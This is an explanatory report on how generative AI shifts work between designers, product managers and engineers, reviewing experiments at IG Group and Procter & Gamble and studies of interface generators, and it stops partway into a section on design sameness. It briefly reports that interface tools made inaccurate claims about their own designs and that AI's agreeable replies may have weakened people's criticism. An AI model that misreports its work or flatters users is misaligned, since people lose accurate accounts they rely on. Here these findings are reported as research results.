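# Generative AI, the changing boundaries between designers and other professions, and designers' job security

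## How design work is divided between roles, and how AI can move the divisions

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. It came into wide use at work between 2022 and 2024. It lets people without design training produce screens and pictures, and lets designers who never learned to program produce working software. "Designer" covers several occupations. User-experience (UX) designers decide how a digital product works and looks for the people who use it. Graphic designers make visual material such as logos, packaging and advertisements. Illustrators and concept artists (who draw the characters and settings of games and films before production begins) do related work and are affected by many of the same tools.

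A role boundary separates the tasks of one job from those of another. Employers write some boundaries into job descriptions, but most of those around design are customary. When a boundary moves, a different person may do the task, a designer may feel less secure, and work or jobs may disappear. Each of these can happen without the others, so evidence of one doesn't show that the others have happened.

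### One checkout screen

An online shop, for example, might want a new checkout screen, where customers enter their address and pay. The product manager (PM), who decides what a product team should build and in what order, has noticed that many shoppers fill a basket and leave, so she puts a shorter checkout at the top of the team's list. A UX researcher, who studies how people use a product, watches a handful of shoppers try to pay and finds that most give up when asked to open an account. The UX designer (many companies say "product designer" for much the same job) therefore removes the account step. He also decides the order of the fields, works out what the screen shows when a bank declines a card, and builds a clickable prototype. Once the prototype works well in tests with shoppers, he gives the finished screen designs to a front-end engineer, who writes the code that runs in the customer's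 browser and connects it to the payment service.

A handoff is the point at which one role passes its finished work to the next, and this small project has three. The PM, the researcher, the engineer and the marketer who wants a discount banner on the same page all hold adjacent roles, meaning that they work with the designer and share some of his knowledge. Some companies also employ design engineers, who design an interface and write the code that runs it, which removes the last handoff.

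The division between developers and designers was never sharp. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, an official guide to the two occupations, lists a site's layout as work for both front-end developers and interface designers. Developers integrate applications "such as a retail checkout tool", while designers are responsible for how usable the result is. Both occupations share a single list of duties, which includes prototypes, and some people build a whole site alone. Applicants may not need particular credentials if their earlier work shows what they can do, and no rule stops an employer from having an engineer design a layout.

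### Graphic designers and illustrators

A graphic designer makes the same shop's logo, packaging and sale banner. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, an entry in a US database of occupations, defines the work as graphics for "specific commercial or promotional needs". An illustrator might draw the picture of a parcel that appears once the customer has paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* describes illustrators as people who create pictures for books and magazines and for products such as wrapping paper and greeting cards. O*NET OnLine's *Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators* lists conferring with clients, editors and art directors among their core tasks. Roughly, the graphic designer arranges type, colour and pictures into a message, and the illustrator supplies one of the pictures. The roles overlap, though, and O*NET OnLine includes "technical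 illustrator" among its graphic design job titles.

Their employment differs more than their tasks do. The United States had 265,900 graphic designers in 2024, according to national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. About 18% of graphic designers are self-employed, according to Vault's career guide *Employment prospects*. Among the country's 128,900 web and digital interface designers, 10% are self-employed. Fine artists, a category that includes illustrators, painters and sculptors, held 28,900 jobs in 2025. Of craft and fine artists, 58% are self-employed, and many have a second job.

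The bureau's wage survey leaves out the self-employed. Its figures for May 2025, reproduced in Adobe's *Economic state of creative professions*, show 11,220 employed fine artists, well under half of the jobs in the wider count. If the shop stops commissioning pictures, no payroll job disappears, so evidence of lost work has to come partly from freelance marketplaces.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI images to compete with illustrators, and projects 3% fewer jobs for fine artists between 2025 and 2035. The small projected decline is weak reassurance, because *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology advances at its historical pace. The bureau acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

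### Jurisdiction

Sociologists call a profession's control over a set of tasks its jurisdiction. The current form of the idea comes from Andrew Abbott of the University of Chicago. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott (1986) argued that earlier scholars had looked too much at how professions organise themselves and too little at who controls the work. In Abbott's account, professions compete for work, and this competition drives their history. To test this on lawyers, Abbott collected complaints about unqualified legal practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950, and noted which work was in dispute and who was taking it. Abbott found that lawyers competed mainly with corporations in America and with the state in Britain.

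The full theory followed in Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), where "settlements" are the arrangements that divide work between professions and "disturbances" are the events that upset them. A 2019 review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, explains how divisions change. A social or technical change weakens one group's hold on its tasks or opens a new niche, and groups then compete for the work. One group may take over tasks outright, as psychotherapists took some tasks from the clergy, or two groups may negotiate a division, as lawyers and accountants did. The review includes UX design as an example of a new niche, which computer scientists ignored and schools of information studies began to teach.

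The checkout team has agreed that the designer makes screens and the engineer writes code. A tool that turns a written request into either one disturbs this division, because it lets the designer produce code and the engineer produce screens.

Abbott argues that abstract knowledge lets a profession hold its ground. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes a passage from his book, in which he writes that only such knowledge lets a group "redefine its problems and tasks, defend them from interlopers, and seize new problems". A licence does not have the same effect; beauticians can get one. Most designers have no licence anyway, so the test of abstract knowledge applies to them directly. Drawing a neat form in design software is technique, whereas understanding why shoppers abandon a form, and applying that to a hospital booking page, is closer to what Abbott had in mind. The history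 of librarians suggests what happens to technique. Cataloguing was once an esoteric skill, but librarians codified it into rules and it then passed down to clerical staff. An interface generator trained on thousands of ordinary checkout pages could plausibly do the same to form layout, although Abbott's theory does not guarantee it.

The lawyers Abbott studied also lost work that they did little to defend. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' body, complained that London merchants had set up their own tribunal because they were tired of the High Court's delay and cost. Abbott found little sign that lawyers attacked the arbitrators; the clients had left of their own accord. Designers lose work in much the same way when clients generate pictures instead of commissioning them.

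The theory can predict where groups will contest a task, but its admirers admit that it cannot predict who will win, because it has no formula for weighing the many forces involved.

### Where the work goes

Three things can happen to a designer's tasks when a team starts using AI. The first is that other people take them over. One product manager (PM) quoted in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) used AI to prototype interface ideas that the team wanted to show users. Another urged fellow PMs to try AI for work their peers do, including coding, design and user research. Some of these PMs saw the new skills as a way to do their own job better and did not think their official responsibilities had grown, so tasks can move between roles without any change in job descriptions.

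Designers can also take over tasks from others. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), summarizing earlier research, describes designers who prototype in code while engineers generate text and layouts. Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and letting AI write the code. In the checkout team, the designer might fix the spacing of the card fields in the live product himself instead of asking the engineer to do it.

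AI can also do the task with hardly any human work. The shop's owner types a request for a picture of a cheerful parcel and puts the result on the confirmation page. This eliminates the illustrator's hours of work rather than moving them to the owner, who spends little time on the task.

*Generative AI & Changing Work* (Law and Varanasi, 2025) reviewed 23 studies, published from 2022 to 2024, of how people in 18 occupations used generative AI. Some workers turned to AI where they would once have turned to a colleague, and in extreme cases they used it to bypass peers and subordinates. But they also had to check and correct what the tool produced, such as gibberish lettering in an image. Law and Varanasi call this work "AI managerial labor". The review is good evidence that these shifts occur, but it can't show how common they are because it left out experiments and mainly quantitative papers.

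### Task, job and occupation

A task is a piece of work that produces a result, such as laying out the card fields. A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does for an employer, or for clients if the worker is self-employed. An occupation is the class of jobs with broadly similar bundles, such as all interface design jobs in the United States. AI acts on tasks, and its effect on a job depends on which tasks the employer then puts into the bundle. Its effect on the occupation depends on how many such jobs employers and clients want done. The Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise says in its 2026 projections that a technology may change the mix of tasks within an occupation without changing overall demand for it.

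Measures of "AI exposure" are easy to misread. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorted 831 occupations into four levels by how well AI's abilities match their tasks and how much people already use AI for such tasks. It states explicitly that exposure does not imply job loss. The categories have two further weaknesses when applied to design. Most of the underlying data leave out image generation, which competes with illustrators. All of the data also treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, although doing one task can help a person do another. For example, the person who lays out the card fields on a payment form may well make a better decision about how to handle a declined card.

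Pay can move separately from employment. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the economics, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that a tool can raise wages by taking over the less expert part of a job, if demand for specialists grows, or lower them by letting anyone do the expert part.

### A calculation with design hours

Suppose a typical project used to need 100 hours of design work. AI cuts that to 70 hours, and 20% of the remaining work (14 hours) passes to PMs, engineers and marketers, leaving designers with 56 hours. The company would then need about 79% more projects (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.79) to keep designers' total hours level.

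In general, if AI saves a share *a* of the hours and a share *s* of the remaining hours passes to other roles, the required growth is 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)) − 1. This rises faster and faster as either share increases.

| Hours saved by AI | Share of the rest passing to other roles | Hours designers keep | Growth in projects needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 76.5% | 31% |
| 30% | none | 70% | 43% |
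| 30% | 20% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 150% |

Whether such growth is likely depends on demand. Cheaper output can raise employment if customers respond by buying much more, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, and can reduce it if they don't. Design is only part of a project's cost, so a saving on design lowers the total by a smaller percentage, and demand has to respond more strongly. If design accounts for 15% of the cost, cutting design hours by 30% makes the project only 4.5% cheaper, assuming that the AI is free and that hours moved to other roles cost the same as before. For such growth, customers would have to order about 17% more projects for every 1% off the price. If AI made the whole project 30% cheaper, including engineering, they would have to order only about 2.6% more for every 1%. Designers' hours may therefore depend as much on how AI changes the cost of engineering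 as on how it changes design.

The other big assumption is that designers take on no work from other roles. If the designer takes over 15 hours of coding per project from an engineer, his hours per project are 71 instead of 56, and the required growth drops to 41%. The example also assumes that designers don't put the time they save back into the project, though they might use it to try more versions of the screen. Finally, the example counts only hours, and an employer could keep total hours level while paying less per hour or dividing the hours among fewer people.

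### Insecurity and displacement

Designers may worry about their jobs long before any of this arithmetic proves right, or even if it never does. In 1984 Leonard Greenhalgh and Zehava Rosenblatt defined job insecurity as "the perceived powerlessness to maintain ...". Psychologists still cite this definition, and In-Mind's *Job insecurity climate* quotes it. It requires that workers want the job to continue, see a threat to it, and feel unable to do much about the threat. Two designers who expect the same reorganisation can therefore differ in how insecure they feel if only one believes that learning to code will help.

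Researchers later distinguished two forms of job insecurity. Quantitative job insecurity is the worry about losing the job itself. Qualitative job insecurity is the expectation of losing valued features of the job, such as working conditions, promotion prospects or pay growth. The checkout designer may be quite sure of his salary and still dread a future in which the PM generates the screen and he tidies it up. A survey that covered only the risk of redundancy would miss this qualitative insecurity.

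Displacement is an actual loss of jobs, commissions or earnings because AI, or another worker using AI, does the work. Measures of how workers feel cannot establish that it has happened. The checkout designer could spend two years worrying about a job that nobody ever cuts. The illustrator could lose a commission without worrying at all, because the owner who generated the parcel picture had no reason to tell her about it.

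## Experiments at IG Group and Procter & Gamble on doing another role's work

Whether an employer can give a designer's tasks to a colleague depends partly on how well the colleague does them with AI. In 2024 researchers tested this kind of substitution at two large companies, though neither experiment involved designers. At IG Group, a British firm that offers derivatives trading, marketers and software developers wrote articles that web analysts normally write. At Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, commercial and research staff developed product ideas, a task the firm usually has them do together.

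### Writing articles at IG Group

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied when generative AI lets people do another occupation's core tasks as fast and as well as its members. Their 78 participants at IG included 12 web analysts, who write the investing articles on the company's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists from the same department, who knew roughly what the analysts did but had never written such an article. The other 40 were technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

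The researchers randomly assigned access to IG's own generative AI tool. Each participant planned an article's headings, keywords and main points, then wrote the article. IG executives scored both the plan and the article from 1 to 5 (Harvard Business Review, *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, 2026). The article scores reflected clarity and competence and followed a scoring chart from IG's head of research (Rand, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 2026).

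| Average mark (1–5) | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

The analysts' plans scored about 0.8 points higher than any other group's without AI. That lead disappeared with AI, and marketers and technologists who had AI both outscored analysts who didn't.

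In writing, by contrast, marketers with AI came within 0.04 points of analysts with AI, but technologists stayed about half a point behind. AI hardly changed the quality of the technologists' articles. Harvard Business Review puts their average at 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as the figure with AI, so one of them may have swapped the numbers.

Neither article gives a margin of error, but a rough one can be calculated. Suppose that individual marks had a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.6 points and that half of each group got the tool. The comparison of writing with AI would then involve only six analysts and 13 marketers. The standard error of the difference would be 0.6 × √(1/6 + 1/13) ≈ 0.30 points, for a 95% margin of roughly 0.6 points either way. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real half-point shortfall of marketers against analysts.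 For the technologists' 0.5-point shortfall against the marketers, the standard error would be about 0.21, based on 20 technologists and 13 marketers. The evidence that AI failed to bring technologists level with marketers is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it brought marketers level with analysts.

The experiment randomly assigned access to AI but not people's occupations, so it measures the tool's effect on each group fairly directly but gives weaker evidence about why the groups differed. Developers may know less about marketing, or they may just have cared less about an article on investing.

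AI did save a lot of time. Across all participants, Rand reports, planning took 23 minutes with the tool and about 63 without it, and writing took 22 minutes instead of 87, so the total fell from 150 minutes to 45. If the saving was similar for technologists, they wrote articles in perhaps a quarter of the time, though the articles were no better than before. A company that would otherwise publish nothing, or would have to hire another analyst, might accept articles rated half a point lower, given how quickly they can be written.

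### Knowledge distance

Vendraminelli and colleagues explain these results by knowledge distance, which is how far a worker's expertise is from what a task requires. They use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders. Its position depends on both the knowledge distance and the type of task. Rand compares this to a woodwind player, who can pick up another woodwind instrument fairly easily but will struggle with a violin.

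Interviews after the experiment suggested how distance makes a difference. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that the analysts and marketers shared ideas about audiences and customer engagement, whereas the technologists treated the article as technical documentation. Iavor Bojinov of Harvard Business School is one of the experiment's researchers. The technologists cut "marketing spin", made the text shorter than is best for search engines, and removed calls to action, the lines that ask a reader to do something such as open an account. One data scientist, who admitted to not really understanding the catchy openings the tool suggested, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

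Something similar could happen to the online shop's checkout page. An engineer generates the page and deletes the words "You can change this later" under the delivery options because they look like clutter. A designer who had watched shoppers hesitate there would have kept them.

Harvard Business Review describes another failure, in which many technologists pasted the tool's suggestions into their articles. Pasting and bad editing both come from being unable to judge the text, but they have different consequences. Someone who pastes gets whatever quality the model produces, while someone who edits badly makes the draft worse. Bojinov was describing the first case when he told Charter, a publication about the future of work, that people outside their own field are "just performing at the baseline of the model". None of these accounts gives a score for an unedited draft, so it's unclear which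 failure lowered the technologists' scores more. This matters to employers because, if bad editing caused most of the gap, telling developers to leave the draft alone would close much of it, and a better model would close more.

The marks are also open to question. IG's executives judged the articles as marketing, but at least some developers departed from marketing conventions on purpose. One cut large parts of the AI's text because he preferred articles that are "clear and direct". Some of IG's readers may share his taste, which the executives' marks don't measure. Figures on how many readers finished an article or opened an account might show whether they do.

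Knowledge distance is also less precise than its name suggests. The experiment had only two groups of outsiders, near and far, and defined both by occupation, so it gives no way to work out in advance whether, for instance, a product manager is near to interface design or far from it. This could lead to circular reasoning, where people conclude that a group's distance was large because the group did badly with AI.

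Olga Pirog, formerly IG's global head of data and AI transformation, told Harvard Business Review that the tool produced solid first drafts, leaving expert writers free to refine them. Pirog worries that companies that hire only experts to edit AI output will lose their supply of future experts, because "You cannot develop taste or judgment without doing the work." But Pirog also wants training to focus more on what makes writing good and less on producing hundreds of drafts. These views are consistent only if people can learn judgement by assessing drafts they didn't write. The experiment didn't test whether they can, and the question matters just as much for junior designers whose first layouts now come from a generator.

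### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran a much larger experiment at P&G between May and July 2024. Participants spent a day in an online workshop on real problems from their own business units, such as how to get people to take up a type of product they had never tried. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July session). Each pair had one commercial employee and one from research and development (R&D). Participants with AI first had an hour of training on it.

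The working paper and the later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* describe the same experiment, but the working paper reports 776 participants and the journal version 791. The difference is 15 people who were randomly assigned and took part but left some of the surveys incomplete. Both versions analyse the same 550 proposals and reach the same main estimates for quality. Both also exclude another 35 people, who either arrived too late for random assignment or were too senior for it.

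Raters scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it was produced. The table shows both quality and the change in people's emotions during the task in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
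| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | +0.27 | no clear difference |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations amounts to a score about 10% higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average proposal from one person with AI would score higher than about 64% of proposals from people working alone without it. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.58 standard deviations. Individuals with AI also took about 16% less time than individuals without it, according to the working paper.

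One employee with AI thus did about as well as a pair without it, and once AI was available, a human partner added almost nothing to average quality. However, about 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI. Pairs with AI also had a larger share of top-tenth proposals than individuals with AI, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company that wants decent ideas cheaply could take these results as a reason to have employees work alone with AI, while a company looking for the rare excellent idea has some reason to keep pairs.

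The scoring has weaknesses. The 22 raters, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues call experts, were business and engineering students or recent graduates, and the correlation between different raters' scores was only about 0.2. Averaging roughly three ratings per proposal helps, and random disagreement is more likely to hide a real effect than to create one. A shared preference for long, fluent text would be a bigger problem, because individuals with AI submitted nearly 890 words on average and those without it about 380. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports no link between length and quality among people without AI, but that is weak evidence about proposals more than twice as long. The paper's better evidence is that AI had already improved the five initial ideas that each participant or pair listed before developing one of them.

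P&G also gave financial support to the researchers' institute at Harvard. Four P&G employees are co-authors, and another author was previously a paid consultant to the company. The authors say they kept full intellectual independence.

### Commercial and technical proposals

The most direct evidence on role boundaries comes from raters who placed each proposal on a seven-point scale from commercial to technical. Among people who worked alone without AI, commercial staff leaned towards commercial ideas and R&D staff towards technical ones. Among those with AI, the difference largely disappeared, and the more technical proposals scored neither better nor worse than the others. Proposals from pairs without AI tended to cluster towards one end or the other, probably because one partner dominated, while those from pairs with AI spread more evenly.

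One possible reason is that the same model wrote much of the text for both groups. Many participants took more than three quarters of their sentences from the AI, and proposals made with AI resembled one another more than those made without it. To see how much people contributed, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same problems alone. Its answers were far more alike than the ones people wrote with AI, so people did shape the results. Participants whose proposals were entirely AI text had sent about 24 prompts on average, which suggests they didn't just paste the first reply. Even so, technical content in a commercial manager's proposal doesn't prove that the manager understood it or could defend it in a laboratory.

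The researchers also compared employees who regularly develop new products with those who seldom do. With AI, individuals who regularly did so improved by 0.43 standard deviations. The others improved by 0.32, about the same as the 0.31 gained by pairs without AI that had an experienced member. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can substitute for the guidance of a colleague who knows the task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups performed almost identically when working alone without AI, averaging 0.01 and −0.01, so AI had no gap in individual performance to close. Experience seemed to help only in pairs, since those without an experienced member gained almost nothing without AI. IG's planning task is the harder test because the outsiders started well behind.

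The emotional results are encouraging but narrow. Before and after the task, participants rated their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress. They had enrolled in a company programme to learn about generative AI, and the best proposals would be presented to their business unit's leaders. The questions did not cover job insecurity, and a person can enjoy working with AI for a day while worrying about how it will affect their job in a few years. People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, so their better mood did not come with greater confidence in their work.

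### Planning and execution

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that AI breaks down "functional silos", while Vendraminelli and colleagues describe a wall that remains despite AI. Differences in what the participants made explain most of this conflict. A P&G proposal had a name, a recommended solution, a rationale, a list of the critical work still to do, and a note of the support it would need. Nobody designed a bottle or produced an advertisement. The proposals were much closer to IG's outlines than to its finished articles, and AI removed the differences between groups in those outlines too.

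The P&G participants were also closer together, working in the same business units on familiar products. They had been at the company for ten years or more on average. In IG's terms, they were near outsiders doing a planning task. The IG gap appeared only when distant outsiders had to produce finished work. P&G's experiment included neither distant outsiders nor finished work, so it could not have detected such a gap.

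Two details in *The Cybernetic Teammate* fit this reading. AI raised the raters' scores for novelty, impact and business potential, but made no significant difference to feasibility, the score most closely related to execution. It also seemed to make people worse at choosing among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI (picking at random would give 20%). The final proposals were still better with AI because it had improved all five ideas. The paper suggests that AI's agreeable replies may weaken criticism, or that people may absorb ideas less deeply when AI helped to produce them. Unlike IG's developers, these people knew their field, so impaired judgement can affect insiders too.

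Candelon and Bojinov attribute the contrast between planning and execution to the kind of knowledge each requires. A plan follows a template, so even a novice can tell whether the AI's suggestions are reasonable, but writing an article involves many small decisions about tone and emphasis that people learn to make through experience. If they are right, whether the outsider can check the result probably matters more than the stage of the work. A designer who generates code is doing execution, but can at least see whether the button works. It is harder to check a planning decision such as whether the shop should shorten its checkout at all or first fix its delivery prices. Neither experiment covered that kind of planning, since IG's participants worked from a topic and P&G's from a problem that senior managers had already picked.

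The experiments offer little support for designers' hope of keeping the "strategic" part of the job while others produce the screens. Outsiders with AI caught up fastest at outlining and proposing, and fell short where the work needed a trained eye for detail.

### From text to images and interfaces

Both companies tested text, and the results may differ for images. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired members of the American public with a human or an AI to make online ads. The 2,234 participants produced 11,024 ads. Teams with an AI partner made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but all-human teams produced better images. Human and AI partners could both generate images with DALL-E 3, so the difference in image quality probably came from how they chose and refined the images. People who delegated more to the AI tended to get better text but not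 better images. When the researchers ran the ads on the social network X, the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

IG's marketers might therefore have done worse if they had been asked to illustrate the article. But none of this tests professional design skill, because the participants weren't designers.

In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople of similar education the same image generator. In one task, participants wrote prompts to copy a picture as closely as possible, and in another they tried to make an image as different from it as they could. Software measured how similar the images were. The artists produced closer copies and more divergent images. They had used AI more before the experiment, which the researchers took into account. Their experience, which averaged 22 years, still gave them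 an advantage even though the tasks required no drawing.

Eisenmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the prompts itself, a comparison missing from the accounts of the IG study. It matched the artists at copying and did slightly better than them on average in the creative task, though it never beat the best humans. The artists' expertise therefore gave them an advantage over amateurs using the same tool, but not over the tool working alone. The tool alone may be the more serious threat to illustrators, because a client who can get an acceptable picture without an artist doesn't need to find a talented amateur. The creativity measure has limits, though, since an image can be very different from the original and still be useless on a book cover.

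Interfaces are harder to judge by eye than pictures. The shop's checkout page must also work when a bank declines a card and when a blind customer uses software that reads the screen aloud. A colleague who generates an attractive main screen may never check these cases. If IG's pattern applies here, the product manager who has studied abandoned baskets for years is probably a near outsider for an ordinary checkout page, and an engineer who maintains the shop's databases is probably a distant one. The front-end engineer may be near on layout but distant on what shoppers need. These are extrapolations from an experiment on articles. Charter asks whether the result would hold if engineers, product managers and marketers each built a product feature with AI. An experiment that gave four professions the same interface generator comes closer to answering that.

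If the pattern does hold, narrow specialists are at more risk than broad ones. Bojinov told Charter that he expects knowledge of a field to remain vital but doubts that people will still make a career of search engine optimisation alone. A designer who only produces icons or banner layouts is in a similar position, because many people in related roles could take over the work. Fewer could replace a designer who also tests products with users and can explain why a design fails.

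The short tasks also limit the results. IG's participants wrote one article and P&G's attended for one day, so nobody saw how the work performed, took corrections and tried again. A developer who cut calls to action might stop after an editor had restored them twice. Over months, a product manager who generates screens and hears a designer's comments on them becomes less of an outsider. But longer projects also create problems that one-off tasks can't show, such as a checkout where six people have each added their own style of button.

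The biggest change since the experiments has been in the models, as far more capable tools have replaced the 2024 ones that both companies used. If outsiders perform at the model's baseline, their work improves whenever the model does, even if they learn nothing. Candelon and Bojinov accept that the wall will move as AI improves. The half-point gap at IG is best read as a result for one company's tool in 2024, and it may be much smaller now for similar articles. Skill at judging AI's output could hold its value longer than skill at producing the work, but only while people judge that output better than AI can.

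## Four professions given the same interface generator

In *The GenUI Study*, Chen, Knearem and Li (2025) gave 37 employees of a large North American software company the same generative interface tool between September and November 2024. The tool turned a written description, sketch or screenshot into detailed, clickable screens. Over a week, each participant worked on an imaginary phone app for short mindfulness activities for at least two hours of their own time, kept a daily journal and then gave an interview.

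Everyone had the same tool, but each profession had a different task.

| Profession | Task | What they valued | Where they got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 UX designers | A detailed five-screen prototype introducing a new feature | Many options quickly, and routine screens | New screens that didn't match earlier ones |
| 7 product managers | A short requirements document for a new feature | Pictures of the product before a designer had drawn any | Moving or refining single elements |
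| 12 software engineers | A basic web version of the app's interface, with no designer assigned | A visual guide before committing to code | Changing a draft without starting again |
| 7 UX researchers | A plan for finding out which features people want | Screens to show colleagues and test participants | Linking screens into a sequence |

Only the designers and engineers had to deliver an interface. The study had no control group and nobody scored the screens, so it is evidence of what people tried and how they felt about it, but not of whether an engineer's screens were as good as a designer's.

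Product managers benefited most from seeing their own words turned into screens. One had asked for a "modern" app, got something much cleaner-looking than intended, and decided to leave the word out of the requirements. Engineers differed in how much detail they needed. One preferred polished screens, while another could start coding from a few square boxes. A researcher who needed screens for a study no longer had to ask a designer and said, "I was able to do it myself".

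The designers were less enthusiastic about the tool. One could draw an interface by hand in Figma, designers' usual program, faster than the tool could make it from a sketch. Another thought the tool should serve "Leadership/engineers first; designers last".

By their own account, non-designers could produce a first draft of an ordinary screen, an illustration for a proposal, and rough material for early research. They couldn't reliably make precise changes, keep the style and navigation consistent, or bring the screens up to the standard of a released product. Chen and colleagues call this "good first draft, tough last mile".

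Designers ran into the same faults. One asked the tool to remove some items from a three-by-three grid, and it left holes where they had been. But a designer can move the screens into Figma and repair them, whereas several of the other participants didn't know such programs. Both people cited in the study for noticing accessibility faults, which make an interface harder for disabled people to use, were designers. Two people are too few to prove anything, but the result is consistent with knowledge distance affecting which mistakes people see.

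Polished drafts also discouraged people from exploring alternatives. One engineer complained of "too much 'doneness'", which made it hard to throw a draft away. For *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 12 UX designers and 12 product managers use Google's interface generator Stitch in August 2025. Nobody started over with a new prompt to try a different design. This may be partly because each person had only 20 minutes. The study wasn't designed to compare the two professions.

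### How good the screens are

In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) asked 92 students, nearly all in computer science, to rate ten prototypes of a system that plans activities for autistic pupils. Five AI tools had each made one prototype from the same prompt, and a researcher with UX experience had made the other five. The students weren't told which were which. They rated each prototype from −3 to +3 on eight pairs of adjectives, four about usability (such as confusing or clear) and four about appeal (such as conventional or inventive). Scores between −0.8 and +0.8 count as neutral.

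The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each prototype.

| Average score | Five AI-made | Five human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Appeal | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| "Conventional" to "inventive" only | −0.40 | −0.52 |
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The prototypes differed significantly, but the differences did not consistently depend on whether a human or an AI had made them. An AI-made prototype came first overall (0.72), a human-made one was just behind (0.70), and another human-made one came last (0.11). The students found both kinds conventional, and the human-made ones slightly more so. These scores don't support Chen, Du and colleagues, who cite the study as showing that AI-made prototypes scored lower on originality.

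One researcher made all five human-made prototypes, so the study compares five tools with a single person and doesn't show that AI now equals professional designers. The students also saw only still pictures of the prototypes and couldn't try the buttons.

Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative UI*, a Google Research paper, that their system's interfaces were worse than those made by human experts, though at least comparable in half of cases. They also found large improvements over earlier models.

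The tools have been weakest at how an interface behaves. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the 120 interfaces that five tools produced from 24 tasks. The tools also explain their designs, for instance by stating that a page has tabs that work from the keyboard. Two evaluators checked these statements against the interfaces. If partly implemented statements count as half, 75% of the statements were true overall, compared with 66% in tasks about how an interface behaves.

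Each prompt also implied two principles of good design without naming them. The eight tasks about behaviour implied 16 principles, such as preventing errors and letting people recover from them. Four of the five tools implemented at most one of these, and the fifth implemented six. The same tools did far better on structure and visual style, where most met at least three quarters of the principles.

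The online shop's product manager could therefore get an attractive, confidently justified checkout page that gives customers no way to continue when the bank declines a card. The prompts only implied these needs, so an explicit request might well have produced better results, but the person writing it would have to know what to ask for.

The benchmark *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI models on explicit requests. Eleven models worked directly in Figma on 84 tasks with a total of 783 screens. Each brief listed the screens, their content and the links between them, and supplied colours, components and images. Professional designers then compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them.

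Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and earned 86.7% of the available points on a 22-item scoring guide. Three AI models applied the guide, including Opus itself, which could bias the scores, but their preferences matched the designers' in about 77% of comparisons. Still, 70% of the evaluated runs had too much empty space, 68% had errors of data or logic (such as a progress bar that didn't match its number), and 65% had poor alignment or spacing. These rates appear to pool all the models, so the best one probably did better. No human designer attempted the tasks, so it isn't clear how many such faults a professional would leave in a first draft.

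### How defaults fill the gaps

Suppose the product manager asks a generator for "a short, friendly checkout". The request sets the length and suggests a tone, but leaves open the typeface, the spacing, the order of the fields and the wording of every error message. The model fills these gaps with patterns common in its training data, and the platform adds its own templates and components. The product manager checks that the finished page looks right, asks for a warmer blue and keeps everything else, so most of the design decisions come from the model and the platform rather than from anyone on the team.

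If thousands of people do this with the same few tools, their products may become more alike. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students vibe-coded, each for a different real business, from taco trucks to a Saudi industrial contractor. The course recommended one tool, Lovable, and the marking scheme rewarded original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

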